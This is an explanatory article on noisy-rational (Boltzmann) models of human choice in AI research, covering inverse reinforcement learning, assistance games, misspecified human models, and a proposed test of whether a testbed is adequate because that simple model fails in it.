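# Using the failure of simple human models as a test of environment adequacy

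## Noisy-rational human models and the testbeds that rely on them

In AI research, a testbed is an environment, with tasks and a scoring rule, where researchers try out a method before anyone depends on it. Many testbeds contain only the AI system and its surroundings, such as a maze or a game. Others also contain a person, because the method has to work out what somebody wants or help them get it. Real people are too slow and expensive for a training run of many thousands of episodes, so researchers usually replace them with a human model. This is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the situation and the person's goal.

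The usual choice of human model is the noisy-rational (or Boltzmann-rational) model, which describes a person who picks good actions more often than bad ones and whose mistakes are random. If such a crude model works perfectly well in a testbed, good results there may be little evidence of how a method will perform with real users. One could therefore count a testbed as adequate only if the noisy-rational model fails in it.

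*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver soup. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a much larger testbed, modelled on the video game Minecraft, for *AssistanceZero* (2025). A simulated person can see the plan of a house and starts to build it, while an AI assistant that cannot see the plan has to guess what to build from the person's actions. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. During training, all of the simulated person's actions are drawn from a human model.

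### From values to probabilities

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the cook is standing and what is in the pot. An action is something the person can do in that state. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state or action. Rewards add up over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Walking to the onion crate brings no immediate reward, but it has a high value if it leads to soup.

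The noisy-rational model turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

An action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. Suppose a cook can use a nearby pot, with a value of 1, or a distant one, with a value of 0.

| β | Nearby pot (value 1) | Distant pot (value 0) |
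|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 0 the cook chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of a mistake falls to zero. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values, so adding 10 to both would change nothing in the table. The cook therefore makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely, which is a good part of the model's appeal.

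A claim about the "right" β is meaningless without a reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so choices can reveal only the product of β and the rewards, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

A modeler can also compute Q in more than one way, assuming either that the person acts perfectly after the current step or, as Cundy and Filan (2018) note in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the person keeps making noisy choices. A cook who expects to fumble later should put a lower value on carrying a full pot past an open drain.

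### Ranking whole trajectories

A second version of the model applies the same rule to entire courses of action. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its probability rises exponentially with its total discounted reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ))

The two versions can give different probabilities, as in a small example from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses one turn at a time, using values that assume perfect driving afterwards, the two roads out of A look equally good, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues regarded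 this as a defect of the step-by-step version, since routes with the same reward should be equally likely.

The step-by-step version can be repaired by changing what counts as value. Instead of crediting a road with only the best route beyond it, one can use the quantity (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), which is larger when several good options remain open. With two equally good routes ahead, the shared road gains (log 2)/β in value. Its weight in the formula doubles, the driver takes it two thirds of the time, and each route is back at one third. (This works exactly when actions have predictable results. With chance involved, matters are messier.)

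In either version, once the state and the person's goals are known, earlier actions don't help predict the next one. Under the model, a driver who has taken the long way four days in a row is no more likely to take it on the fifth. The model's mistakes are random in this sense, and Laidlaw and Dragan found that it fails here because real people tend to repeat their mistakes.

### Where the formula came from

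The formula predates the AI research that uses it. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on which other items are available. From this Choice Axiom, he proved that each item can be assigned a positive number such that the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all available items. Setting each number to exp(βQ) gives the noisy-rational model.

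Pitis gives a short argument for the exponential. Suppose the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The difference between a and c is the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, while the corresponding odds multiply. The only increasing function that turns sums into products is an exponential, so with three or more actions the odds must be exponential in the difference in value.

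The model also has a psychological reading, which goes back to L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. In this reading, the person knows what they want, but random noise disturbs their impression of each option's true value, and they pick whichever option looks best at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, this process matches Luce's axiom for choices among both pairs and triples only if the noise follows the double exponential distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

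Under Luce's axiom, how finely a designer divides up the available actions can change the predictions, even if the person's goals stay the same. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the one distinct response about 9%.

Chatbot training uses the same formula in another form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry rule of 1952. Under this rule, the probability of preferring output i to output j is 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), where r is the score. This is the noisy-rational formula for two options,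 with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. If one output scores 1 point higher than the other, the probability of preferring it is 73.1%, as in the kitchen example.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the rule to pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where a difference in ratings predicts who will win. The formula needed an adjustment because under Bradley-Terry the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the right answer becomes more obvious, whereas people have some constant chance of making a mistake.

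### Running the model backwards

So far the model has gone from goals to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way and infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is how plausible each reward function was beforehand. The middle term comes from the human model, and without one we can't infer what people want from what they do.

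Suppose a cook wants either onion soup or tomato soup, and the two are equally likely at the start. Reaching for an ingredient has a value of 1 if it belongs in the soup the cook wants and 0 if it does not. If the cook reaches for an onion, an assistant that assumes β = 1 raises the probability of onion soup from 50% to 73.1%, and after three onions in a row to 95.3%. An assistant that assumes β = 5 reaches 99.3% after one onion. A higher β makes each action count as stronger evidence. If the cook wanted tomato soup and grabbed the first onion by accident, the assistant that assumes β = 5 would be nearly certain of the wrong soup.

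Behaviour rarely identifies a reward function completely. For example, any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every action is equally good. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with a related ambiguity by requiring the predicted behaviour to match certain totals in the observed behaviour, such as miles driven on each type of road, and then choosing the most random distribution that did so. This is the principle of maximum entropy, and it gives the trajectory formula directly.

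The same reasoning extends beyond demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as noisy-rational choices from a set of options, even if nobody lists the options. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on. The robot can therefore interpret being switched off as a choice of stopping over whatever it was about to do, and infer that its plan was probably bad.

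### Assistance games

In standard IRL, the machine watches a person who acts as if alone, whereas in an assistance game both act in the same environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the general form of this game. A human H and an assistant R receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that might represent a recipe or the plan of a house. The game begins with θ and the initial state drawn at random from a known distribution. Only the human sees θ, so the assistant has to learn about it during the game.

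A policy π is a player's rule for choosing actions. The human's policy can use θ, while the assistant's can use only the history of states and actions so far. Together they earn the joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

Here E is the average over possible goals, starting states, and chance events. For any fixed human policy, the best assistant maximizes J. The best assistant generally changes with the human policy, so the choice of human model matters.

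A game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how the human's and robot's policies depend on each other. The human first makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, rather than one of each, which are worth 1. If the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and expects the human to ignore it, it concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 47.84. But if both understand that making one of each signals near indifference, the human can do that and the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human does better by choosing a first action that is worth slightly less but tells the robot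 how weak the preference is.

A noisy-rational person who attends only to the immediate task would make that choice only occasionally, by accident. Recent formulations allow for deliberate signalling. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, lets the human's strategy depend on the robot's current beliefs about the goal.

### Why the model became the default

Early IRL assumed that people act optimally. Under this assumption, any suboptimal action has zero probability, so a single mistake can permanently rule out the person's true goal. The noisy-rational model gives every action a nonzero probability, so a mistake only weakens the evidence for that goal. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), several groups arrived at this model at around the same time and for different reasons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification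 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes most IRL algorithms as assuming optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour, or a close variant that rewards randomness directly.

The model is also flexible for one with a single parameter, β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that raising β from zero to infinity takes the model from random choice to perfect choice.

The biggest practical advantage of a noisy-rational model is probably that it needs so little data. A researcher who already knows the reward function needs no recordings of people, except any used to choose β. If the reward is unknown, a handful of weights may be enough to describe it. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a model to copy recorded human actions. It can pick up habits that no simple formula would predict, but it needs many recordings from the environment in question and may not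 carry over to a new one.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted a noisy-rational model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. The model described each route with just 22 numbers, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. It was trained on a fifth of the usable trips, and its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance drivers travelled on the rest. The fastest route covered 72.4%. That is a real improvement, but the fastest route was already a decent guess, and taxi drivers who know their city are about as favourable a case as there is for this kind of model.

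### When the assumed model is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model a method assumes and the way people behave. The model can have the wrong value of β, as when the method uses β = 5 for someone whose choices fit β = 1, or the wrong form, so that no value of β describes the person properly.

Cundy and Filan describe someone who wants to cross a city and chooses between walking and taking a taxi, because those have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster, but the person doesn't think of it. An algorithm that assumes they weighed every option may infer that they passed over the bicycle because they enjoy sitting in taxis. More observations of the same habit would only make the algorithm more confident in this inference. Misspecification differs in this way from ordinary noise, which tends to average out as data accumulate.

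Few researchers who use the noisy-rational model believe it is literally true. Anca Dragan, a co-author of several of the papers above, said in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, "It can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong." The error matters more in some cases than in others. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports very poor inferences when a method assumes a short-sighted person is noisy-rational, while *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that a well-chosen β can approximate many known biases.

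Whether a simple human model fails also depends on who acts as the human in the testbed. If a simulated person draws actions from the noisy-rational formula, then a method that assumes the same formula with the same β has an exactly correct model of that person, regardless of how real people behave.

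## What the test asks and what counts as failure

Under this rule, a testbed is adequate only if the noisy-rational model fails in it. No published work appears to set this out as a formal standard, so it is best treated as a proposal that extends what researchers already do in nearby fields.

The closest precedent comes from work on teams of AI agents. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular testbed in which each agent controls one army unit in a battle. Ellis and colleagues trained "blind" agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number. These agents should have lost if the battles were unpredictable enough to require reacting to events. In some scenarios they won about as often as agents that could see, and they failed to learn a good policy in only four. Ellis and colleagues then built a replacement with random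 teams and starting positions, where blind agents fail. The rule about human models follows the same pattern, except that it handicaps the model of the person instead of the agent.

### Necessary, sufficient or just evidence

The words "only if" make failure a necessary condition for adequacy. A testbed is inadequate if the noisy-rational model succeeds on it, and may still be inadequate for some other reason if the model fails.

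Failure alone does not show that an environment is adequate, as the history of Overcooked illustrates. Many researchers used the game to test coordination with strangers, and agents that learn it by playing with copies of themselves often do badly with unfamiliar partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a wider range of starting situations during training, without adding unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, the gap between an agent's score with its usual partner and its score with strangers shrank from 61 points to 8. Much of the failure had come from agents landing in situations they had never seen. The paper called the game "inadequate" for testing coordination with strangers.

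A weaker reading treats the model's failure as one piece of evidence that a testbed is adequate. Suppose the noisy-rational model fails in 90% of adequate testbeds and 45% of inadequate ones. A failure then doubles the odds that a testbed is adequate, while a success divides them by 5.5. The necessary reading is the extreme case where the 90% becomes 100%, so a single success by the model rules a testbed out. If the 45% becomes zero instead, a single failure shows that the testbed is adequate, which is the sufficient reading. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the rule as worded is a stronger claim than the evidence reading.

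### What adequacy is for

Whether a testbed is adequate depends on what it is for. In *Model Evaluation*, a philosophical account of how to judge scientific models and other tools, Parker (2020) calls a tool adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if its users are very likely to achieve that purpose. The type of use includes who uses the tool, how, and in what circumstances. Here the tool is a testbed, and the purpose is to predict from a method's results there how well it will work with real people. A testbed can be inadequate for that purpose but adequate for another, such as checking whether a planning algorithm runs fast enough.

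Roboticists often check this kind of adequacy directly, by running the same methods in a simulator and on real machines. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposes measuring the correlation between the two sets of scores. If it is near zero, improvement in the simulator doesn't predict improvement on the real robot. *X2Real* (2026) describes its simulator as "adequate" for evaluating real robots, based on a 0.84 correlation in how far the robots got with their tasks. The correlation for outright success on the same tasks was 0.74. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two methods may care more about rankings than scores, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that ordinary correlation doesn't directly measure whether a simulator ranks methods correctly.

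The same check is possible when the simulated part is a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents. It concludes that an agent's success with a simulator "only shows that it can handle that simulator". *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

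Direct checks require real people to try every method. The noisy-rational test can take much less work, since its simplest form needs only recordings of people acting in the environment. However, it measures what we want to know only indirectly.

### Failure to predict

A human model can fail when used to predict what people do, infer what they want, or train an assistant to help them. One small example covers all three failures. It is adapted from one that Laidlaw and Dragan used to motivate their human model, the Boltzmann policy distribution.

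Someone walks to work by a route that takes 22 minutes, although another route takes 20. They want to arrive quickly and have no fondness for the longer way. Perhaps they learned it in their first week and never looked at a map again. If the value of a route is minus its length in minutes and β is 1 per minute, the noisy-rational model gives the longer route a probability of

1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

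The probability of seeing it four days in a row is 0.12 to the fourth power, or about 0.0002. The model's probability for the fifth day is still 0.12, because it doesn't depend on earlier choices.

The usual measure of predictive failure is cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the actions people really took:

−(1/n) Σₜ log P(aₜ)

Here n is the number of actions and P(aₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action at time t. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the noisy-rational model scores 2.13 on the walker, while flipping a coin between the routes would score 0.69. Any positive β makes the longer route less likely than the shorter one, so the best available setting is β = 0, which gives the same score as the coin flip.

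A model that assumes people form habits gives the longer route a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n days on that route. Its probabilities for the first four days are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These multiply to 0.2, about a thousand times the probability the noisy-rational model gave those days. The habit model's cross-entropy is 0.40, and it gives the longer route a probability of 83% on day five.

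### Failure to infer the reward

So far the modeler knew that the walker cared only about time. Suppose instead that the longer route runs through a park, and that the modeler thinks the walker might value walking through it as much as saving θ minutes. In fact, θ = 0. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm starts with equal probabilities on θ = 0 and θ = 4. If θ were 4, the park route would be two minutes better than the other, and the noisy-rational model would give it a probability of 0.88. Each morning that the walker takes the park route therefore multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 4 by about 7.4. After four such mornings, the odds are roughly 3,000 to 1 for the false conclusion that the walker values the park.

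This is the same error as with the taxi rider who never thinks of the bicycle. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), explained on the podcast AXRP that the algorithm doesn't settle on the true goal because the noisy-rational model would then have to treat a repeated mistake as chance, like a coin that comes up tails every time.

One way to measure this failure is by the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the squared difference between the parameters, which is 4² = 16 for the walker. Raw distances can mislead, however. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant puts it far from the original without changing which behaviour it favours, while two reward functions with tiny values can be very close and favour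 opposite behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and solves it by putting reward functions into a standard form before comparing them.

The other measure is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward:

J(best policy for the true reward) − J(best policy for the inferred reward)

Both terms use the true reward to score the policies. On the walk to work, the loss is two minutes a day. In a town without parks it would be zero, and in a town where the park route takes 3.5 minutes longer it would be 3.5 minutes. Hong and colleagues preferred to measure distance because no general limit on the loss is possible without knowing where someone will use the inferred reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) warns that judging a reward by the behaviour it produces can also hide errors. For example, an inferred θ of 1 would be wrong,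 but it would still favour the 20-minute route to work, so the loss there would be zero.

Both measures require knowing the true reward from a source other than the behaviour. If the walker really loves the park, the algorithm has made no mistake. Researchers can meet this requirement by assigning the goal themselves, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they showed participants in the Minecraft testbed which house to build.

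### Failure to help

The walker now has an assistant, which can wait on one of the two routes each morning with a coffee that the walker values as much as three minutes saved. An assistant trained with the noisy-rational model, and told that the walker cares only about time, waits on the 20-minute route every day and never meets the walker. An assistant trained with the habit model has to guess on the first day but then always picks the right route. Over five days, the second assistant delivers coffee worth an expected 13.5 minutes to the walker, while the first delivers none.

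That difference is the measure of failure in assistance:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ₁) − J(πᴴ, πᴿ₀)

As before, J is the joint expected return, πᴴ is the person's actual behaviour, πᴿ₀ is the assistant trained with the noisy-rational model, and πᴿ₁ is the one trained with a better model. Both terms must use the same people. In simulations for *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), each assistant worked best with the human model used to train it. That result doesn't show which assistant would work better with anyone else. The researchers then recruited 300 people for a game in which both players had to reach the same goal. The assistant whose human model covered people's beliefs about the AI's intentions did better than the one whose model covered only their behaviour.

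The three kinds of failure don't always occur together. Suppose nobody tells the assistant that brings the walker coffee what the walker wants, and it infers that the walker loves parks. It then gives the park route a probability of about 88% and turns up in the right place. It predicts and helps well, but it is wrong about what the walker wants. The error does harm only when the walker moves to a new town and the assistant recommends a detour through a park.

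A model can also predict behaviour badly when the reward inferred from that behaviour is correct. A cook might always go the long way around the counter, which the noisy-rational model would predict badly, and still reach for an onion every time. An assistant could easily work out that the cook wants onion soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisy-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone, which seems too strong as a general claim. Someone applying the rule therefore has to say whether they mean a failure to predict behaviour or a failure to infer the reward, and the choice should depend on what the testbed is for.

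### Trying a simple and a richer model

One model's failure is hard to interpret on its own, so the natural remedy is to try a richer human model in the same environment, such as one trained by behaviour cloning (a form of imitation learning).

| Noisy-rational model | Richer model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | People's behaviour has patterns that the simple model misses |
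| Succeeds | Succeeds | The environment gives little reason to prefer the richer model |
| Fails | Fails | Unclear: the actions may be unpredictable, or something may be broken |
| Succeeds | Fails | Suspect the richer model, or a simulated person built from the simple one |

The walker's commute belongs in the top row, as do the simulations in *Human irrationality*, where a correct model of the person's bias gave much better reward inferences than the noisy-rational model. In environments like these, a method that handles only random slips ought to do visibly worse than one that also handles habits, and a testbed for such methods should reveal that difference.

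If both models succeed, the rule rejects the testbed. This can happen with real human behaviour. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites several studies in which simple economic models predicted people about as well as flexible machine learning did. In one, the task was to predict the sure payment a person would consider as good as a two-outcome lottery. Such choices leave little patterned error for a method to cope with, but the case for rejecting the testbed is weaker if its eventual users will be just as predictable.

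A double failure technically satisfies the rule but reveals very little about the environment. Liang separates two causes of prediction error. A model may miss a real relationship in the data, or the data may leave out whatever drives the behaviour. If people value the same lottery differently depending on how it is presented, no model that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict their answers perfectly. Recording how the lottery was presented might improve the predictions, but a more complex formula based on the same data won't.

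When only the simple model succeeds, the richer one has probably memorized quirks of its training data and so does badly on new data. Laidlaw and colleagues had 18 recorded episodes from five people, so they scored their behaviour-cloning models by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. Flexibility also makes a model's success less impressive. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends judging a model both by how well it predicts and by how much conceivable behaviour it rules out. The other explanation for why only the simple model succeeds is that the "person" in the testbed is itself a noisy-rational simulation, so no richer model could beat the simple one.

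### A baseline and a threshold

The comparison also needs a floor, such as the score of an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the correct response to some requests is to leave the database unchanged. Without that figure, a score of 40% might look like a modest achievement.

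A human model should at least predict actions better than random guessing. In the Minecraft testbed, a model that approximates noisy rationality had a cross-entropy of 12.23 on the actions of people building alone, against 1.89 for the best behaviour-cloning model. Laidlaw and colleagues gave no score for random guessing, but the game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so spreading probability evenly over all of them would score about 9.9 with natural logarithms. Guessing only among legal actions would do better still. If the reported figures also use natural logarithms, the noisy-rational model predicted worse than random guessing.

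Economists combine the floor and the ceiling in a measure called completeness:

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible, the ceiling, scores 1. The ceiling matters because some behaviour is harder to predict, and *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) stresses that the same accuracy can therefore mean different things in different domains. Nobody knows the best achievable error in a complicated game, so the richer model's error has to be used instead. With the coin flip as the baseline and the habit model as the ceiling, the noisy-rational model of the walker scores about −4.9.

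Most cases are less clear-cut, and the test's result can depend on details of the scoring. Suppose a second walker takes the longer route on three days out of ten. With β fixed at 1, the noisy-rational model has a cross-entropy of 0.73, which is worse than the coin flip's 0.69. Fitting β to the walker's own choices gives a value of about 0.42 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.61, below the coin flip's. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) draws a related distinction between scoring a theory at its best fit and scoring it on the full range of predictions it allows. Fixing β and fitting it are both defensible, but a researcher who has already seen both results can choose whichever gives the preferred answer.

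The remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the data. Parker similarly says that anyone evaluating a model first needs to understand what would count as success. A test of prediction might specify that researchers fit β on one group of people, score both models on another group, and count the noisy-rational model as failing if its completeness is below one half. The one-half cutoff is arbitrary. Parker notes that how reliable a tool has to be can depend on the stakes, so a testbed for a robot that hands people tools may need a stricter standard than one for a video game. Tests of reward inference and assistance need their own thresholds, in units that matter for the task, such as minutes lost per walk or soups delivered per game.

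## Ruling out failures caused by a bad setup

If the noisy-rational model misses a threshold that researchers set in advance, people's mistakes may have a pattern that the model can't represent. But the formula also needs a goal, a value of β, a list of the person's options, an account of what the person knew, and a calculation of each option's value. If any of these is wrong, the model can fail even when people's mistakes are random.

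The four checks below are in this order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, fitting β requires knowing what the person wanted.

### 1. A known goal

Consider again the person who walks to work by a 22-minute route when a 20-minute one is available. All of these accounts predict that behaviour equally well:

| What the walker wants | How the walker chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive quickly | Keeps to the first route learned |
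| Nothing in particular | Takes the longer route whatever the goal |
| To be on the longer route | Always does the most appealing thing |
| To avoid the longer route | Always does the least appealing thing |
| To arrive late | Acts like a creature of habit with the opposite goal |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the reward function it is given.

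More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The potential loss is also large. Whatever a machine does based on this evidence, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the stranger accounts. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program can already generate the person's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into an account of someone who wants nothing and acts that way regardless. That account is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The true account is probably a good deal longer, since it has to include the strength of each of the person's biases,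 though they argue for this last step without proving it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so preferring simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites either.

The noisy-rational model avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. This is reasonable, but if the assumption is wrong, the behaviour alone may never reveal the error.

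Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ran into the same difficulty in practice. They simulated 12 kinds of people in small grid mazes, most of them biased, and trained a neural network to learn how each kind planned and what they wanted. Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 2.6% of the maximum when the network started with no assumption about the quality of the planning, and 86.4% when it started out as a near-perfect planner. Another version, which first learned how people planned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others, reached 89.5%.

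Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the goal, as in the Minecraft testbed. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues had people steer a dot across coloured tiles while the screen showed how many points each colour was worth.

Showing people a points table doesn't guarantee that they want points. Some may prefer to finish early or to see what happens if they do something silly. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They also paid participants by the hour, so a higher score earned no extra money. It would help to pay by score and to ask people afterwards what they were trying to do.

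### 2. A fitted β

Once the goal is known, fitting β is simple. If r(cᵢ) is the reward from the i-th choice a person made, the best-fitting value is

β̂ = argmax_β Σᵢ [ β r(cᵢ) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c)) ]

The inner sum covers all the options the person had at that moment. The bracketed expression is the log of the probability the model gives to the person's choice.

Researchers often skip fitting β and set it to 1 or another convenient number. Laidlaw and Dragan, for example, used β = 10 for the noisy-rational model in Overcooked. They chose the lowest value at which the computed policy still earned a meaningful score, rather than fitting β to recordings of people. A lower value might have predicted people better. Setting β = 0 amounts to random guessing, so a β fitted to enough data should never predict people much worse than random guessing does.

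Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the choice of β matters. They simulated noisy-rational people on coloured grids, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. One method estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from five more pieces. They compared it with a method that always assumed β = 1 and with one that used the true β.

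Assuming β = 1 led to much worse inferences when people were much noisier than that value implies, but did little harm when they were more careful. In the noisy case, the fitted method did about as well as the one given the true value. Without a good estimate of β, it is therefore better to guess too low than too high.

The soup example shows why. A cook who wants tomato soup and has a true β of 1 reaches for an onion by mistake 26.9% of the time, and an assistant that assumes β = 5 then becomes nearly certain that the cook wants a different soup. If the true β is 5 and the assistant assumes 1, the cook makes this mistake only 0.7% of the time, and it leaves the assistant much less certain.

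More generally, if a mistake leaves the person worse off by g, the model gives that mistake a probability of at most exp(−β̂g) under the true goal. For g = 1, this limit is 0.37 when β̂ = 1 and 0.007 when β̂ = 5. With a high β̂, a single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the true goal. In the kitchen, more observations would correct both assistants, because the cook reaches for the correct ingredient more often than not. With only five pieces of feedback, mistakes have little chance to average out.

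The maze simulations by Shah and colleagues show the same asymmetry. For simulated people who planned well but acted noisily, assuming noisy rationality earned 90.7% of the maximum reward, while assuming perfect rationality earned only 8.5%. For those who were perfectly rational, wrongly assuming noise reduced the reward much less, from 87.3% to 73.9%.

A fitted β can also compensate for some mistakes that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic. Fitting β improved the inferences for the first two biases. For a simulated person with both, the default β gave a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 means acting on the true reward function and 1 means acting at random. The fitted β reduced this to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a method that was given the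 exact biases.

Fitting β made no difference for optimism. The best value varied a lot between reward functions, so a β fitted on some didn't carry over to the rest. When the optimism was strong, no candidate reward function reproduced the person's behaviour well.

Extreme short-sightedness caused a different problem. The noisy-rational model could fit the behaviour closely, but so many reward functions fit it equally well that the true one was impossible to identify.

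The same researchers then tried the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Demonstrating a path meant steering a dot that took six steps a second and kept sliding if they did nothing, while a comparison only required saying which of two finished paths was better, with no time limit. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth.

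Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was only seven people, but the contrast is plausible because the same person can have a low β with an awkward controller and a high β when answering a simple question. A testbed that uses both kinds of feedback therefore needs a separate β for each.

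### 3. The right options and beliefs

In these simulations, an optimist is someone with a false belief about what will happen next. No value of β can represent a false belief, because β only controls how reliably a person picks the better option. The modeler has to get the person's options and knowledge right separately.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper pack that contains more. Because the shopper saw only one option, the purchase reveals nothing about what the shopper wants. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs wrongly concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts. This is the same mistake as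 assuming that the taxi rider thought of the bicycle.

Freedman and colleagues then ran simulations in four grid worlds with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The simulated person picked the best path from one random set of paths, and the robot assumed that the person had picked from a different set. The researchers measured how many fewer points the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options.

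In most cases the error caused no loss of points, because the robot ended up with the same plan. When the person had missed the best path but the robot's list contained everything the person had considered, the average loss was only 0.228 points. The average rose to 2.059 points when the robot's list also left out some of the person's real options, and the largest single loss was 24.7 points.

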